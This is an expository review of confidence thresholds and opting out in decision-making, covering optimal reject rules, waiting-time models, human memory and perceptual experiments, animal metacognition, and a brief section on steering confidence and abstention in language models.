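Engineers call this Chow's reject rule, after Chow (1970), who worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states the rule for a machine that sorts observations into two classes. The machine finds the more probable class and rejects the observation if that class's probability is below a threshold, which depends on the relative penalties for errors and rejections. If the penalty relative to a correct answer is 1 + k for an error and 1 for a rejection,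 the threshold is 1 − 1/(1 + k), or k/(1 + k).

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require an exact probability. If a rejection is penalized a fifth as much as an error, the machine only has to determine whether the probability that its answer is correct is above 0.8, so it would give the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96.

In models of two-option experiments where confidence never falls below 0.5, the rule can favor declining only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the gain for a right one.

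Declining a trial can also be worthwhile because it saves time. *Time-varying decision boundaries* analyses an agent that may decline a trial, earning nothing but starting the next one sooner. If declining saves D seconds, and the agent can earn q per second by doing other trials, then declining is equivalent to a sure reward of qD. The rate q also determines how long an agent should wait for a reward.

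### Giving up a wait

Suppose a correct choice in a waiting-time task earns a reward of 1 after a delay that follows an exponential distribution with mean T. With this distribution, a reward that has not arrived yet is as likely to arrive in the next second as it was in the first. While waiting, the agent gives up q per second, the amount it could earn by moving on.

The longer nothing arrives, the more likely it is that the choice was wrong. After t seconds without a reward, one possibility is that the choice was wrong, which had a probability of 1 − c from the start. The other is that the choice was right but the reward is slow, which has a probability of c·exp(−t/T). The agent's confidence is now the second of these divided by their sum:

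c(t) = c·exp(−t/T) / (1 − c + c·exp(−t/T))

This is simpler as odds, because the odds of being correct just shrink exponentially:

c(t)/(1 − c(t)) = (c/(1 − c))·exp(−t/T)

If the choice was right, the reward arrives at a rate of 1/T per second. Waiting therefore earns c(t)/T per second on average, and it is worthwhile as long as this is more than q. In other words, the agent should stay while c(t) is above qT. This product is the action threshold, and the agent compares it with a confidence that falls throughout the wait. Since c(t) never rises again, the agent should leave as soon as the two are equal. Setting the odds of c(t) equal to the odds of qT and solving for t gives

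t = T ln[ (c/(1 − c)) · (1 − qT)/(qT) ]

If c is below qT at the start, the formula gives a negative time, so the agent should leave at once. If qT is 1 or more, waiting is not worthwhile even for an agent certain it was right.

In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) derived the same formula for a task in which rats chose between two odours. They used Bayes' rule to find the probability that the reward arrives in the next instant, given that it has not arrived so far. They then set the resulting rate equal to the average reward rate for the session and solved for time. The formula gives a wait of zero when confidence is below qT.

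The real task differed slightly from the idealised one. The delays followed an exponential distribution with a constant of 1.5 seconds, starting at 0.5 seconds and capped at 8 seconds. Lak and colleagues also withheld the reward on 10–15% of correct trials to see how long the rats would wait. Under the formula, an agent with a confidence of 1 would wait for ever, but a rat that had learned about the missing rewards could never be certain of getting one.

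If T is 1.5 seconds and q is 0.2 per second, the threshold qT is 0.3. The two trials from the worked example had confidences of 0.65 and 0.95. In the first, the odds are 1.86, so the agent should wait 1.5 × ln(1.86 × 2.33), or 2.2 seconds. In the second, the odds are 19, so it should wait 5.7 seconds.

Taking the logarithm apart shows how each stage affects the wait:

t = T × (log odds of c − log odds of qT)

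The cost of time, q, appears only in the last term, which is the same on every trial. Changing q therefore lengthens or shortens every wait by the same amount, as long as no wait reaches zero. Degraded confidence changes the first term and brings the waits on different trials closer together. The table gives the waits in seconds for an agent that meets the two kinds of trial equally often.

| | Wait at c = 0.65 | Wait at c = 0.95 | Difference | Average |
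|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 2.20 | 5.69 | 3.49 | 3.94 |
| Cost of time halved | 3.53 | 7.02 | 3.49 | 5.27 |
| Log odds of confidence halved | 1.74 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 2.61 |
| Confidence taken from a random trial half the time | 3.07 | 4.82 | 1.74 | 3.94 |

The difference in waiting time between the trials is half as large for both of the last two agents, but only the first of the two also has a shorter average wait. When Lak and colleagues silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of their rats, the rats behaved more like the last agent. Their waiting times depended less on confidence, but the average stayed the same.

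However, a flatter slope does not prove that confidence is damaged. An agent with perfect confidence that ignored it on half of trials, and waited for a time typical of some other trial, would also produce the last row. Wrong beliefs about the delay can flatten the slope too, because T multiplies everything else. An agent with perfect confidence that believed the mean delay was 0.75 seconds would wait 1.77 and 3.51 seconds, almost exactly as long as the agent in the third row.

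### Soft thresholds

So far, the agent has applied its threshold with perfect consistency. Real subjects sometimes answer when they are unsure and decline when they are fairly sure. A common way to allow for this is to make the probability of declining a logistic function of the threshold minus confidence:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(τ − c)))

Here τ is the action threshold, the confidence at which the agent is equally likely to decline or answer, and β is the slope. Suppose τ is 0.8. With a slope of 10, the agent declines 82% of the time when its confidence is 0.65 and 18% of the time when it is 0.95. With a slope of 40, the figures are 99.8% and 0.2%, close to a hard threshold. With a slope of zero, the agent declines half the time whatever its confidence.

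The slope describes how consistently action follows confidence. A shallow slope can arise in several ways. The threshold may be hard on every trial but move between trials. If it varies around 0.8 according to a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal one, with a standard deviation of 0.18, the result is exactly the curve with a slope of 10. An agent may also compare payoffs imprecisely, so that it makes more mistakes when the options are nearly equal in value. In a task with a penalty, declining is worth (1 + k)(τ − c) more than answering. The same imprecision about value then gives a slope 5.5 times steeper when the penalty k is 10 than when it is 1, so a harsher penalty would sharpen the threshold as well as raise it.

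A third possibility is that the threshold is hard and constant but looks soft because confidence was measured imprecisely. The experimenter may have used a rating, perhaps given several minutes before the subject decided whether to answer, that only approximates the confidence that guided the decision.

Waiting adds its own noise because the animal has to judge how much time has passed. Lak and colleagues found that their formula fit the rats' average waits well but underestimated how much the waits varied. Following earlier research on timing, they therefore assumed that errors in judging time have a standard deviation of 0.3 times the time elapsed. In the worked case, the standard deviation is 0.7 seconds for the shorter wait and 1.7 seconds for the longer one. Even with the right confidence and threshold, a rat may leave too early because it overestimates how long it has waited.

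### Incentives and withheld answers

*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) examines how people decide which answers to give when they may leave some out, as a witness does in court. In its model, a person retrieves the best answer available, assesses the probability that it is right, and volunteers it if this probability reaches a threshold that depends on the payoffs. Metacognitive sensitivity, the slope and the threshold separately affect the accuracy of the volunteered answers in this model.

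In their first experiment, 71 students took a test of 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Some students wrote their own answers and others picked from five options. They first had to answer every question and rate the probability that each answer was right. They then took the same test again, but could leave questions blank. One group gained a shekel for each correct answer and lost a shekel for each error, while another group lost ten shekels for each error. To earn the most on average, students in the first group should answer only when the probability of being right is above 0.50, and those in the second only when it is above 0.91.

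People's decisions to volunteer or withhold an answer closely followed their confidence. Volunteered answers had an average confidence rating of 0.89, and withheld answers 0.29. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated each person's threshold by finding the rating that, used as a hard threshold, reproduced the most decisions. These thresholds accounted for 92% of decisions, which left little for a softer threshold to explain. The average threshold was 0.61 with the small penalty and 0.84 with the large one.

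| Format | Loss for an error | Best threshold | Estimated threshold | Volunteered answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Own answer | 10 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 88% |
| Five options | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 84% |
| Five options | 10 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 91% |

When students had to answer every question, they got 47% right in the first format and 64% in the second. They were much more accurate when they could withhold answers, and the larger penalty raised their accuracy further. Almost all of the improvement came from choosing which answers to give, since only about 1% of answers changed between the two tests. The students rated their confidence before they heard about any penalty, so the penalty could not have affected those ratings, though it may have affected how sure they felt during the second test.

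People moved their thresholds in the right direction, but by less than the payoffs called for. The exact distances are hard to interpret, partly because the estimates are upper limits. Any threshold between the chosen rating and the next lower one the person used would fit equally well. Koriat and Goldsmith also promised that nobody would have to pay for losses, so the ten-shekel penalty was less of a deterrent than it sounds. They calculated which threshold would have earned each person the most, given that person's actual ratings, and found that people had chosen fairly well.

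The effect of format is harder to justify. People were more reluctant to volunteer an answer they had picked from a list, even though the payoffs were the same in both formats. Poor calibration does not explain this, because average confidence was about three percentage points above accuracy in both formats. Something other than the payoffs seems to have raised the threshold for volunteering an answer, although the rating scales also differed, and the multiple-choice scale started at 20%.

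A strict confidence threshold makes people withhold some correct answers, and they withhold more as the threshold rises. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person whose answers are spread evenly over eleven confidence levels, from 0 to 1, and whose confidence is perfectly calibrated. This person gets half of all questions right if forced to answer. If the person volunteers only answers with a confidence of at least 0.5, 75% of the volunteered answers are right, but the share of all questions answered correctly falls to 41%. With a threshold of 0.9, 95% of the volunteered answers are right, but only 17% of all questions are answered correctly. Moving from forced answering to a threshold of 0.5 therefore raises accuracy by 25 points and reduces the share of questions answered correctly by 9 points, while moving from 0.5 to 0.9 raises accuracy by 20 points and reduces that share by 24.

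A sensible threshold helps little if confidence is misleading. In a second experiment, 30 students answered a mix of ordinary questions and "deceptive" ones, which tend to make people confident in a wrong answer. For example, many people say Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia. Students gained one shekel for each correct answer and lost one for each error.

The estimated thresholds were 0.68 for the ordinary questions and 0.63 for the deceptive ones, which is not a reliable difference. But volunteered answers were right 75% of the time for ordinary questions and 21% of the time for deceptive ones, when people needed 50% to break even. The deceptive questions were also harder, but that was not the main reason for the gap. Koriat and Goldsmith put together a set of ordinary and very difficult questions on which people did about as badly when they had to answer everything (11% correct,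 against 12% for the deceptive set). When people could choose which of these questions to answer, 63% of their answers were right.

People did poorly on the deceptive questions mainly because their confidence was inaccurate. Their average confidence was 0.32 and their accuracy was 0.12, so they were overconfident. A higher threshold would have saved them some money by making them withhold answers, but it could not have made them good at choosing which answers to give, because their ratings hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The rank correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.26, compared with 0.90 for ordinary questions.

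People also used a higher threshold when they had rated their confidence in every answer before taking the optional test. Their average was 0.75, compared with 0.56 for people who took the optional test first, but the difference was reliable only for the deceptive questions. Asking people for their confidence may therefore change the threshold that the experimenter wants to measure.

Experimenters can estimate a person's bias towards answering even without confidence ratings. *No Special K!* (2007) reports two experiments on questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, with penalties of 0.25 or 4 points per error. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the best confidence thresholds for answering are 0.2 and 0.8, respectively. In the first experiment, people also gave their best guesses for the questions they had left unanswered, so the share of right answers they had volunteered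 can be compared with the share of wrong answers they had volunteered. If the first share is much larger, people were good at choosing which answers to withhold. If both shares are high, they were keen to answer.

### When skipping does not help

Koriat and Goldsmith's students had time to think. In *The limits of metacognitive control during perceptual decision-making*, Al Dowaji, Xu and colleagues (2025) expected that the option to skip would also help people who had to decide quickly. In three experiments, it did not reliably improve their accuracy.

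In the first two experiments by Al Dowaji and colleagues, people saw two flickering squares and had 1.5 seconds to say which was flashing more often. They gained 1 point for a correct answer and lost 3 for missing the deadline. An error lost them 1 point in the first experiment, which had 24 participants, and 3 points in the second, which had 26. Everyone did the task both with and without the option to skip a trial for no points by pressing the space bar. The ratio of skipped trials to other trials was 0.04 with the 1-point penalty for errors and 0.09 with the 3-point penalty. Accuracy on the trials people did not skip was 82% in the first experiment and 84% in the second, compared with 82% and 83% when they could not skip.

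In the third experiment, Al Dowaji and colleagues asked 36 people whether a patch of 100 dots contained more red or green dots. They used a pre-test to find a difficulty and deadline at which each person would get about 80% of trials right, then added a harder level and a shorter deadline. People lost 2 points for each error or late answer. With the longer deadline, they skipped about 17 hard trials for every 100 they completed, compared with 11 for easy trials. With the shorter deadline, they skipped about 21 hard trials and 12 easy ones per 100 completed. Accuracy was again no better than without the option to skip.

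Al Dowaji and colleagues conclude that people could monitor their performance but could not use the skip option strategically. This conclusion places the failure in the second stage. The payoffs give it some support, but the strength of that support varies across the three experiments.

In the first experiment, the best confidence threshold was 0.5, so skipping was never better than guessing. People were therefore right to skip rarely, and the lack of improvement doesn't indicate poor control.

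In the second experiment, the best threshold was 0.75. The observer in the worked example, whose accuracy without skipping is also about 84%, would skip 27% of trials at this threshold and be right on 92% of the rest. People skipped only about 8% of all trials. Either their threshold was too low or they were too confident. In either case, skipping so few trials could not have raised accuracy much. If the observer skipped only its 8% least confident trials, its accuracy would rise to 87%, and a three-point gain is hard to detect in 26 people whose scores have a standard deviation of six or seven points.

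The third experiment gives stronger evidence that people skipped too little. On hard trials with the shorter deadline, people who could not skip averaged 38 correct answers in at most 60 trials. If most of them completed all 60, they were right about 63% of the time. This accuracy is below the best threshold of 0.67, so skipping all of these trials would have earned more than answering them all. When people could skip, they skipped about one in six of these trials.

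People skipped too little, which explains why they did not earn more but not why their accuracy failed to improve at all. Al Dowaji and colleagues suggest that deciding to skip took time and effort that people could not spare before the deadline. They contrast their task with others in which animals opt out successfully and are not penalized for being late. For example, *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that monkeys judging moving dots were more accurate when they turned down a sure bet than when they were not offered one. Those monkeys had a delay after the dots to decide. In the third experiment, however, a shorter deadline had no clear effect on how often people skipped, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

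Confidence could equally be at fault. People skipped more hard trials than easy ones, but that only required noticing that a trial was hard. If their confidence reflected a trial's difficulty but not the noise on that particular trial, they would skip at random within each level of difficulty, and skipping would not change their accuracy at that level. This fits what Al Dowaji and colleagues found.

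Two other results from the experiments are less informative than they look. People gave fewer correct answers in total when they could skip, but this is expected because a skipped trial can't be correct. People who skipped more were no more accurate than others, but skipping may still have helped them, since people who find a task difficult have good reason to skip more.

Al Dowaji and colleagues collected neither confidence ratings nor guesses on skipped trials. Guesses like those in *No Special K!* would help distinguish the explanations. If people's guesses on skipped trials were close to chance while their other answers were much better, they were skipping the right trials but too few of them, and the threshold would be the more likely explanation. If the guesses were as good as answers on other trials of the same difficulty, then either confidence contained no information about individual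 errors or people were not acting on it, and confidence ratings would be needed to determine which.

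## Can behaviour alone show that there are two stages?

A subject that starts to decline more trials may have become less confident or raised its action threshold. Al Dowaji and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity when their participants skipped too few trials. More trials of the same kind would not have resolved it, because changes in confidence and in the threshold can produce the same actions.

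### What a yes-or-no action leaves open

Suppose that a subject declines whenever its confidence c is below a threshold τ. If something then adds d to its confidence on every trial, it declines when c + d < τ, or equivalently when

c < τ − d

Suppose an animal declines a trial when its confidence is below a threshold. If its confidence rises by d on every trial, it will decline the same trials as if its confidence had stayed the same and its threshold had fallen by d. Fleming and Daw describe an experiment in which Komura and colleagues inactivated neurons in the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, while monkeys judged motion. The monkeys opted out more often but judged the motion as well as before, "as if the monkey lost confidence in its decision". A higher threshold would have had the same effect.

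The scale of confidence is just as hard to recover, because applying the same increasing function to the confidence c and the threshold τ does not change which is larger. If the observer in the worked example squared both, its threshold would go from 0.8 to 0.64 and its confidences on the two trials from 0.65 and 0.95 to 0.42 and 0.90, but it would still decline the first trial and answer the second. Its actions therefore cannot show that it computes a probability, and neither can confidence that rises on correct trials and falls on errors.

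Random variation is also hard to assign to a stage, because a threshold that varies randomly affects a subject's actions in the same way as noisy confidence.

### What other measurements add

Graded actions carry more information than yes-or-no ones. Waiting times can rank a rat's trials by confidence, while opting out only sorts them into two groups. But in the waiting-time formula, adding a positive constant to the log odds of confidence lengthens every wait, and so does lowering the threshold. A longer average wait, like a lower rate of opting out, could therefore reflect either higher confidence or a lower threshold.

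Using signal detection theory, researchers can measure metacognitive sensitivity separately from average confidence. An ordinary, or "type 1", analysis measures how well an observer tells rightward from leftward motion. A "type 2" analysis measures how well the observer's confidence distinguishes correct answers from errors. For a given confidence cut-off, the type 2 hit rate is the share of correct answers with confidence above the cut-off, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of errors with confidence above it.

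With a cut-off of 0.8, the observer in the worked example has a hit rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 29%. With a cut-off of 0.6, the rates are 94% and 72%. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives the type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. This observer's area is 0.80, compared with 0.5 for chance. Changing the cut-off moves the observer along the curve but does not change the area. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* notes that an increasing transformation of confidence does not change the area either.

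Suppose that an experimenter offers this observer a sure reward of 0.6 on some trials and 0.8 on others, and that the observer faithfully rates its confidence on every trial. The table shows how five changes would affect the results, and therefore what each measurement can distinguish.

| Change | Declines when sure reward is 0.6 | Declines when sure reward is 0.8 | Accuracy on answered trials when sure reward is 0.8 | Average rating | Area under type 2 ROC, from ratings |
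|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 33% | 93% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Confidence falls by 0.1 | 20% | 52% | 96% | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Threshold rises by 0.1 for the larger sure reward only | 10% | 52% | 96% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Both thresholds rise by 0.1 | 20% | 52% | 96% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Confidence comes from a random trial half the time | 10% | 33% | 89% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Confidence is intact, but half the bets follow the confidence from a random trial | 10% | 33% | 89% | 0.84 | 0.80 |

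Using two sure rewards helps distinguish a loss of confidence from a change in one threshold, because a loss of confidence affects both bets. But an observer that became warier of gambling in general would raise both thresholds, and its bets would look the same as if it had lost confidence. Only the ratings distinguish these two cases. They also distinguish an observer with noisy confidence from one that often ignores its confidence when it bets.

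The ratings do this only if the observer uses the scale the same way throughout. Someone who becomes warier of gambling may also become warier of giving high ratings. Asking for ratings can also affect the bets, as Koriat and Goldsmith's results suggest.

A change in average confidence ratings without a change in metacognitive sensitivity is ambiguous. In *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance*, Filevich, Koß and Faivre (2020) report that signals related to making a response raised people's confidence ratings without making the ratings a better guide to their accuracy. People may have felt surer, or they may have needed less confidence to give a high rating.

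### The trouble with sensitivity measures

The area under the type 2 ROC curve depends on how difficult the first-order task is. If the motion in the worked example were half as strong, the observer would be right on 69% of trials and the area would fall to 0.66, even though the observer would still use its evidence perfectly. Comparing areas across people or conditions with different accuracy can therefore be misleading.

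Meta-d′ is meant to correct for this. Ordinary d′ is the distance between the two distributions of evidence, in standard deviations, and it is 2 in the worked example. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal signal detection observer would need to produce the observed type 2 hit and false-alarm rates. In the worked example meta-d′ is also 2, and both measures would be 1 if the motion were half as strong. If confidence is based on less information than the choice was, meta-d′ is lower than d′.

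Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, show why a gap between the two measures need not mean that choice and confidence come from different processes. In their model, both come from the same evidence, but a few noisy samples early in a trial can make that evidence seem stronger than it is. If the observer reaches a bound and stops at that moment, its confidence stays too high, and this happens more often on errors.

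They also note that meta-d′ should equal d′ for an ideal observer only if the cut-off for high confidence stays fixed. A variable cut-off lowers meta-d′, so instability in the action stage can look like poor confidence. Even a constant shift in the cut-off may affect the estimate. If confidence is noisier far from the first-order cut-off, as in Shekhar and Rahnev's lognormal model, a stricter confidence cut-off would fall in a noisier region and could lower meta-d′, even though confidence was formed in the same way.

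Another weakness of opt-out tasks is that, with one sure reward, they give at most one point on the type 2 ROC curve. Calculating that point requires knowing how accurate the subject would have been on the trials it declined, which the experimenter has to estimate from trials without the opt-out option. The experimenter then has to assume a shape for the rest of the curve.

### Does declining require confidence?

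All of this assumes that the subject has confidence. That assumption seems safe for people, who can describe their doubts, but researchers who study animals have had to defend it.

The debate began in 1995, when Smith, Schull and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. A third paddle let it swap the current trial for an easier one. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) recount in *Animal Metacognition* that the dolphin used this paddle most for tones about 14 Hz below 2,100 Hz, or an eighth of a semitone. On easy trials it swam to the paddles so fast that its bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics, but on difficult ones it slowed and wavered.

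The dolphin may have declined these trials because it doubted its answers, but there are other explanations:

- It had received mostly time-outs for answering tones just below 2,100 Hz, so it may have learned that those particular tones paid badly.
- It may have sorted the tones into low, middle and high, and pressed the third paddle for the middle ones.
- Neither answer may have attracted it strongly near the boundary, so that the third paddle won by default. This explanation is known as response competition.
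- It may have learned to press the third paddle whenever it noticed itself wavering.

Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, concludes that the dolphin's behaviour is compatible with learned values, response competition and cues from its own behaviour, as well as with introspection. He distinguishes "private" information about a mental state, which only the subject has, from "public" information, such as the dolphin's wavering, which an onlooker could use just as well.

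This distinction matters less for the two-stage model than for claims about introspection. Slow answers are more likely to be wrong, so an animal that judged its accuracy by its own hesitation would be forming a kind of confidence from elapsed time. In some accumulation models of human decisions, confidence also falls as time passes. The other three explanations challenge the two-stage model more seriously because they require no estimate of accuracy.

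### Testing the rivals

An animal that has learned a value for each stimulus should have to learn again when the stimuli change. Smith and colleagues point to an experiment in which Shields and colleagues had rhesus monkeys judge whether two rectangles contained the same density of lit pixels. The densities varied, so no single density marked a trial as difficult, yet the monkeys declined trials most often when "same" and "different" were hardest to tell apart. Their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of six people. The monkeys' choices can't be explained by values attached to particular densities, but the monkeys might still have learned that small differences in density brought little reward. Hampton therefore thinks the result has the same weakness as the dolphin result.

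Memory tests are better because the difficulty of a trial need not be visible. In a 1998 experiment, Smith and colleagues showed monkeys lists of four shapes and then asked whether a single shape had been on the list. The monkeys remembered the middle items least well and declined them most often, although nothing about the test shape indicated its place in the list. One monkey, Baker, also declined many shapes that had not been on the list, even though he was usually right about those. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow on these trials, which would indicate that he was relying on hesitation.

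In all three experiments, the option to decline appeared together with the answers, so response competition remained possible. Response competition is also possible in a test where food is hidden in one of several tubes. Rhesus monkeys, chimpanzees, orangutans and children tend to look down the tubes before choosing if they did not see where the food went. But an animal that knows where the food is may reach for it before having a chance to do anything else.

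Hampton's 2001 experiment separated the two responses in time. A rhesus monkey saw a picture and later had to pick it out from others. At the end of the delay, before the test appeared, the monkey could accept the test and earn a peanut for a correct answer, or decline it and receive a less desirable food pellet. On some trials it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on tests they had to take. They declined more often after longer delays, and overwhelmingly when Hampton had shown them no picture to remember.

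Neither response competition nor hesitation during the test can explain these results, because the monkeys had nothing to answer yet when they made their decision. The pictures changed daily, so the monkeys are unlikely to have relied on learned values for particular pictures. Hampton considers whether the monkeys noticed that they were attentive, perhaps from their posture. But this could explain the trials without a picture only if seeing the picture triggered the attentive state.

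Kornell, Son and Terrace put the meta-decision after the answer instead. Their monkeys bet a large or small number of tokens on each answer before learning whether it was right. They bet more on correct answers, and kept doing so when they moved from perceptual tests to a memory test. Response competition again cannot explain the bets, because they came after the answers, and learned values for the old stimuli would not have helped with the new task. The monkeys may still have used their response times, which were longer before both errors and small bets.

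*Animal Metacognition* also discusses the idea of a middle category. Beran and colleagues gave six capuchin monkeys a choice between "sparse" and "dense" displays. When the monkeys could earn a reward by giving a third response to displays of medium density, they learned to do so easily. When the third response let them decline a trial, they hardly used it. Beran and colleagues then raised the penalty for an error to a 90-second time-out, long enough for about 30 correct trials, but five of the six monkeys still rarely declined.

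Declining is therefore not just a middle category for capuchins. Extending this conclusion to rhesus monkeys, which do decline adaptively, requires a further inference. The two versions also differed in their rewards, since a correct "middle" response earned food and declining did not. Smith and colleagues can partly answer this objection by citing pigeons, which learn associations readily but have not reliably declined difficult trials even when declining earned food.

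### The explanation that remains

Rats have produced results much like those of Hampton's monkeys. Crystal and Foote (2009) describe their earlier experiment in *Metacognition in animals*. Three rats heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long. A correct answer earned six pellets, and an error earned none. On two thirds of trials, a rat could decline the test beforehand and receive three pellets. On the rest, it had to take the test. The rats declined more often when the duration was difficult to classify. Their accuracy also fell more steeply with difficulty on the tests they had to take than on those they chose to take.

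Declining earned three pellets and a correct answer earned six, so the best action threshold is 0.5 if every pellet has the same value. Guessing would be correct half the time, so the rats had nothing to gain by declining. They still declined, which suggests that they valued three certain pellets more than an even chance of six. Crystal and Foote also did not test the rats with new durations, so learned values could still explain the rats' choices.

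In *The comparative study of metacognition* (2008), Smith and colleagues used formal models to show that simple associations with an animal's impressions of a stimulus can make it more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. Many researchers had treated this difference as good evidence of metacognition, since recognising a difficult stimulus would not be enough to produce the difference. Associations with impressions can produce it because an animal can respond only to its impression of the stimulus, which varies from trial to trial.

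Their model gives each response a strength. Suppose that x is the impression of a duration, S and L are the shortest and longest durations, and x lies between them. The strengths decay exponentially from the two ends:

strength of "short" = exp(−λ(x − S))

strength of "long" = exp(−λ(L − x))

Past rewards give the decline response a constant strength A, whatever the stimulus. The strongest of the three responses wins. If k is the midpoint between S and L, and h is half the distance between them, the animal declines when

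|x − k| < h + ln(A)/λ

This is the same rule as comparing distance from the cut-off with a threshold. With ends at −3 and +3, λ at 1 and A at 0.1, the animal declines whenever |x| is below 0.70. The Bayesian observer in the worked example, with its limit of 0.69, declines almost exactly the same trials.

Crystal and Foote accept that the model explains their rats' behaviour and argue that it also explains the behaviour of Hampton's monkeys. They propose that the strength of the answering response would depend on a fading memory trace. When there was no picture to remember, the most recent trace was from the previous trial and would have faded almost completely.

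The model can also explain a result that is hard to explain by learned values. In 2006, Smith and colleagues trained two monkeys to judge pixel density but gave feedback only after every four trials. The monkeys first received all the rewards they had earned and then served all their time-outs, so they could not match an outcome to a display. One of the two still declined adaptively. He switched from "sparse" to "dense" too early, at level 9 of 26 instead of between levels 13 and 14, and his declining centred on this boundary. He declined levels 6 and 13 equally often, although when he answered, he was right 95% of the time at level 6 and 24% at level 13.

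An animal that had learned how much reward each display brought, or that could accurately estimate its chance of being right, would have declined level 13 far more often. Instead, how often the monkey declined varied with the display's distance from his own cut-off. This pattern fits both response strengths and the simplest signal detection account of confidence.

Smith and colleagues have tried to remove the model's other component, a history of rewards for declining. Beran and colleagues asked two monkeys whether displays contained more or fewer dots than a set number. Declining brought only the next random trial, but the monkeys still declined most often when the number of dots was close to the set number. Crystal and Foote object that earlier experiments had rewarded the same joystick movement. In their simulation of the task, food per minute also depended on how attractive declining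 was, because declining avoided 20-second time-outs.

Smith and colleagues reply that declining saves time only if an animal declines the right trials, so it must have some way of monitoring difficulty. This is true, but the relative strengths of the responses would be enough for that. The animal needs an internal quantity that varies with its chance of being right and a level below which it declines, and this is already a two-stage model in the computational sense.

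The rival accounts differ on whether this quantity represents the animal's own decision or only the stimulus. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, whom Crystal and Foote cite, calls the first kind of representation "self-directed" and the second "world-directed". If both accounts predict that an animal will decline the same trials, its declining alone cannot show which is right. Researchers have nonetheless become more confident about metacognition in rhesus monkeys. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports strong evidence that they can monitor some of their memories, and Hampton (2019) thinks that some monkey metacognition appears to involve introspection.

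### Opting out as a third choice

Khalvati and colleagues also propose that opting out competes directly with the first-order answers, but in their account the options compete on expected reward. They applied this account to the two monkeys in Kiani and Shadlen's experiment.

The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that has to act without knowing the true state of the world. The agent keeps a belief state, which here is a probability distribution over the direction and strength of the motion. Each new sample of evidence updates this distribution by Bayes' rule. The probability of "right" is the part of the distribution that lies on the rightward side. When the sure target is available, the agent picks the action with the largest of three values:

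- the probability of "left" times the reward for a correct "left"
- the probability of "right" times the reward for a correct "right"
- the sure reward

If both directions carry the same reward, a single comparison is equivalent to picking the likelier direction and then comparing confidence with the action threshold. The one-stage and two-stage models therefore predict the same actions.

Unequal rewards could distinguish some versions of the two models. Suppose "right" has a 0.6 probability of being correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct "right", 3 for a correct "left" and 0.8 for the sure target. The expected rewards are 0.6 for "right" and 1.2 for "left", so an agent that compares all three actions chooses "left". An agent that first commits to the likelier direction, and only then considers declining, takes the sure target. But if the second agent's first-order choice already takes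 the rewards into account, both agents choose "left".

Khalvati and colleagues estimated the noise in each monkey's evidence from trials without the sure target. They used this to predict confidence for each strength and duration of motion, and had only one more number to fit, the value of the sure reward relative to a correct answer. The model then accounted for 90% of the variation in how often the first monkey chose the sure target across conditions, and 82% for the second. Without further fitting, it also accounted for 90% and 81% of the variation in how accurate the monkeys were when they turned the sure target down.

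The best-fitting values of the sure reward were 0.63 and 0.59, lower than the 0.8 that the amounts of liquid would suggest. Khalvati and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the monkeys valued each amount. But the monkeys may have valued the liquid in proportion to its volume and been more confident than the model predicted. The fitted value sets the threshold, so excess confidence would lower it just as an unusually strong preference for large rewards would.

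The model also shows that errors in confidence need not come from a separate monitoring process. People and animals often overestimate their chance of being right on hard trials and underestimate it on easy ones. The model produces this "hard-easy effect" because the agent has no direct information about how strong the motion is on a given trial, so it has to average over the possible strengths. Its confidence is therefore too high for weak motion and too low for strong motion.

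Choice and confidence both come from one belief state here, as in Kiani and Shadlen's own model, so confidence can be separated from the action but not from the choice.

### Changing each stage directly

Researchers can alter a language model's internal activity and tell it which threshold to use. Kumaran and colleagues gave models 1,000 four-option questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. They used the calibrated probability of the first answer as the measure of confidence. In Gemma 3 27B, they added activity patterns that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence trials. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. A mediation analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to changed confidence and 26.2% to a changed decision rule.

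However, the probability of abstaining partly determined both which trials were used to build these patterns and how changes in confidence were measured. The measure of confidence therefore included some of the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence still predicted which questions it declined. But they had measured that confidence before giving the instruction, so this result does not show that the instruction left confidence unchanged.

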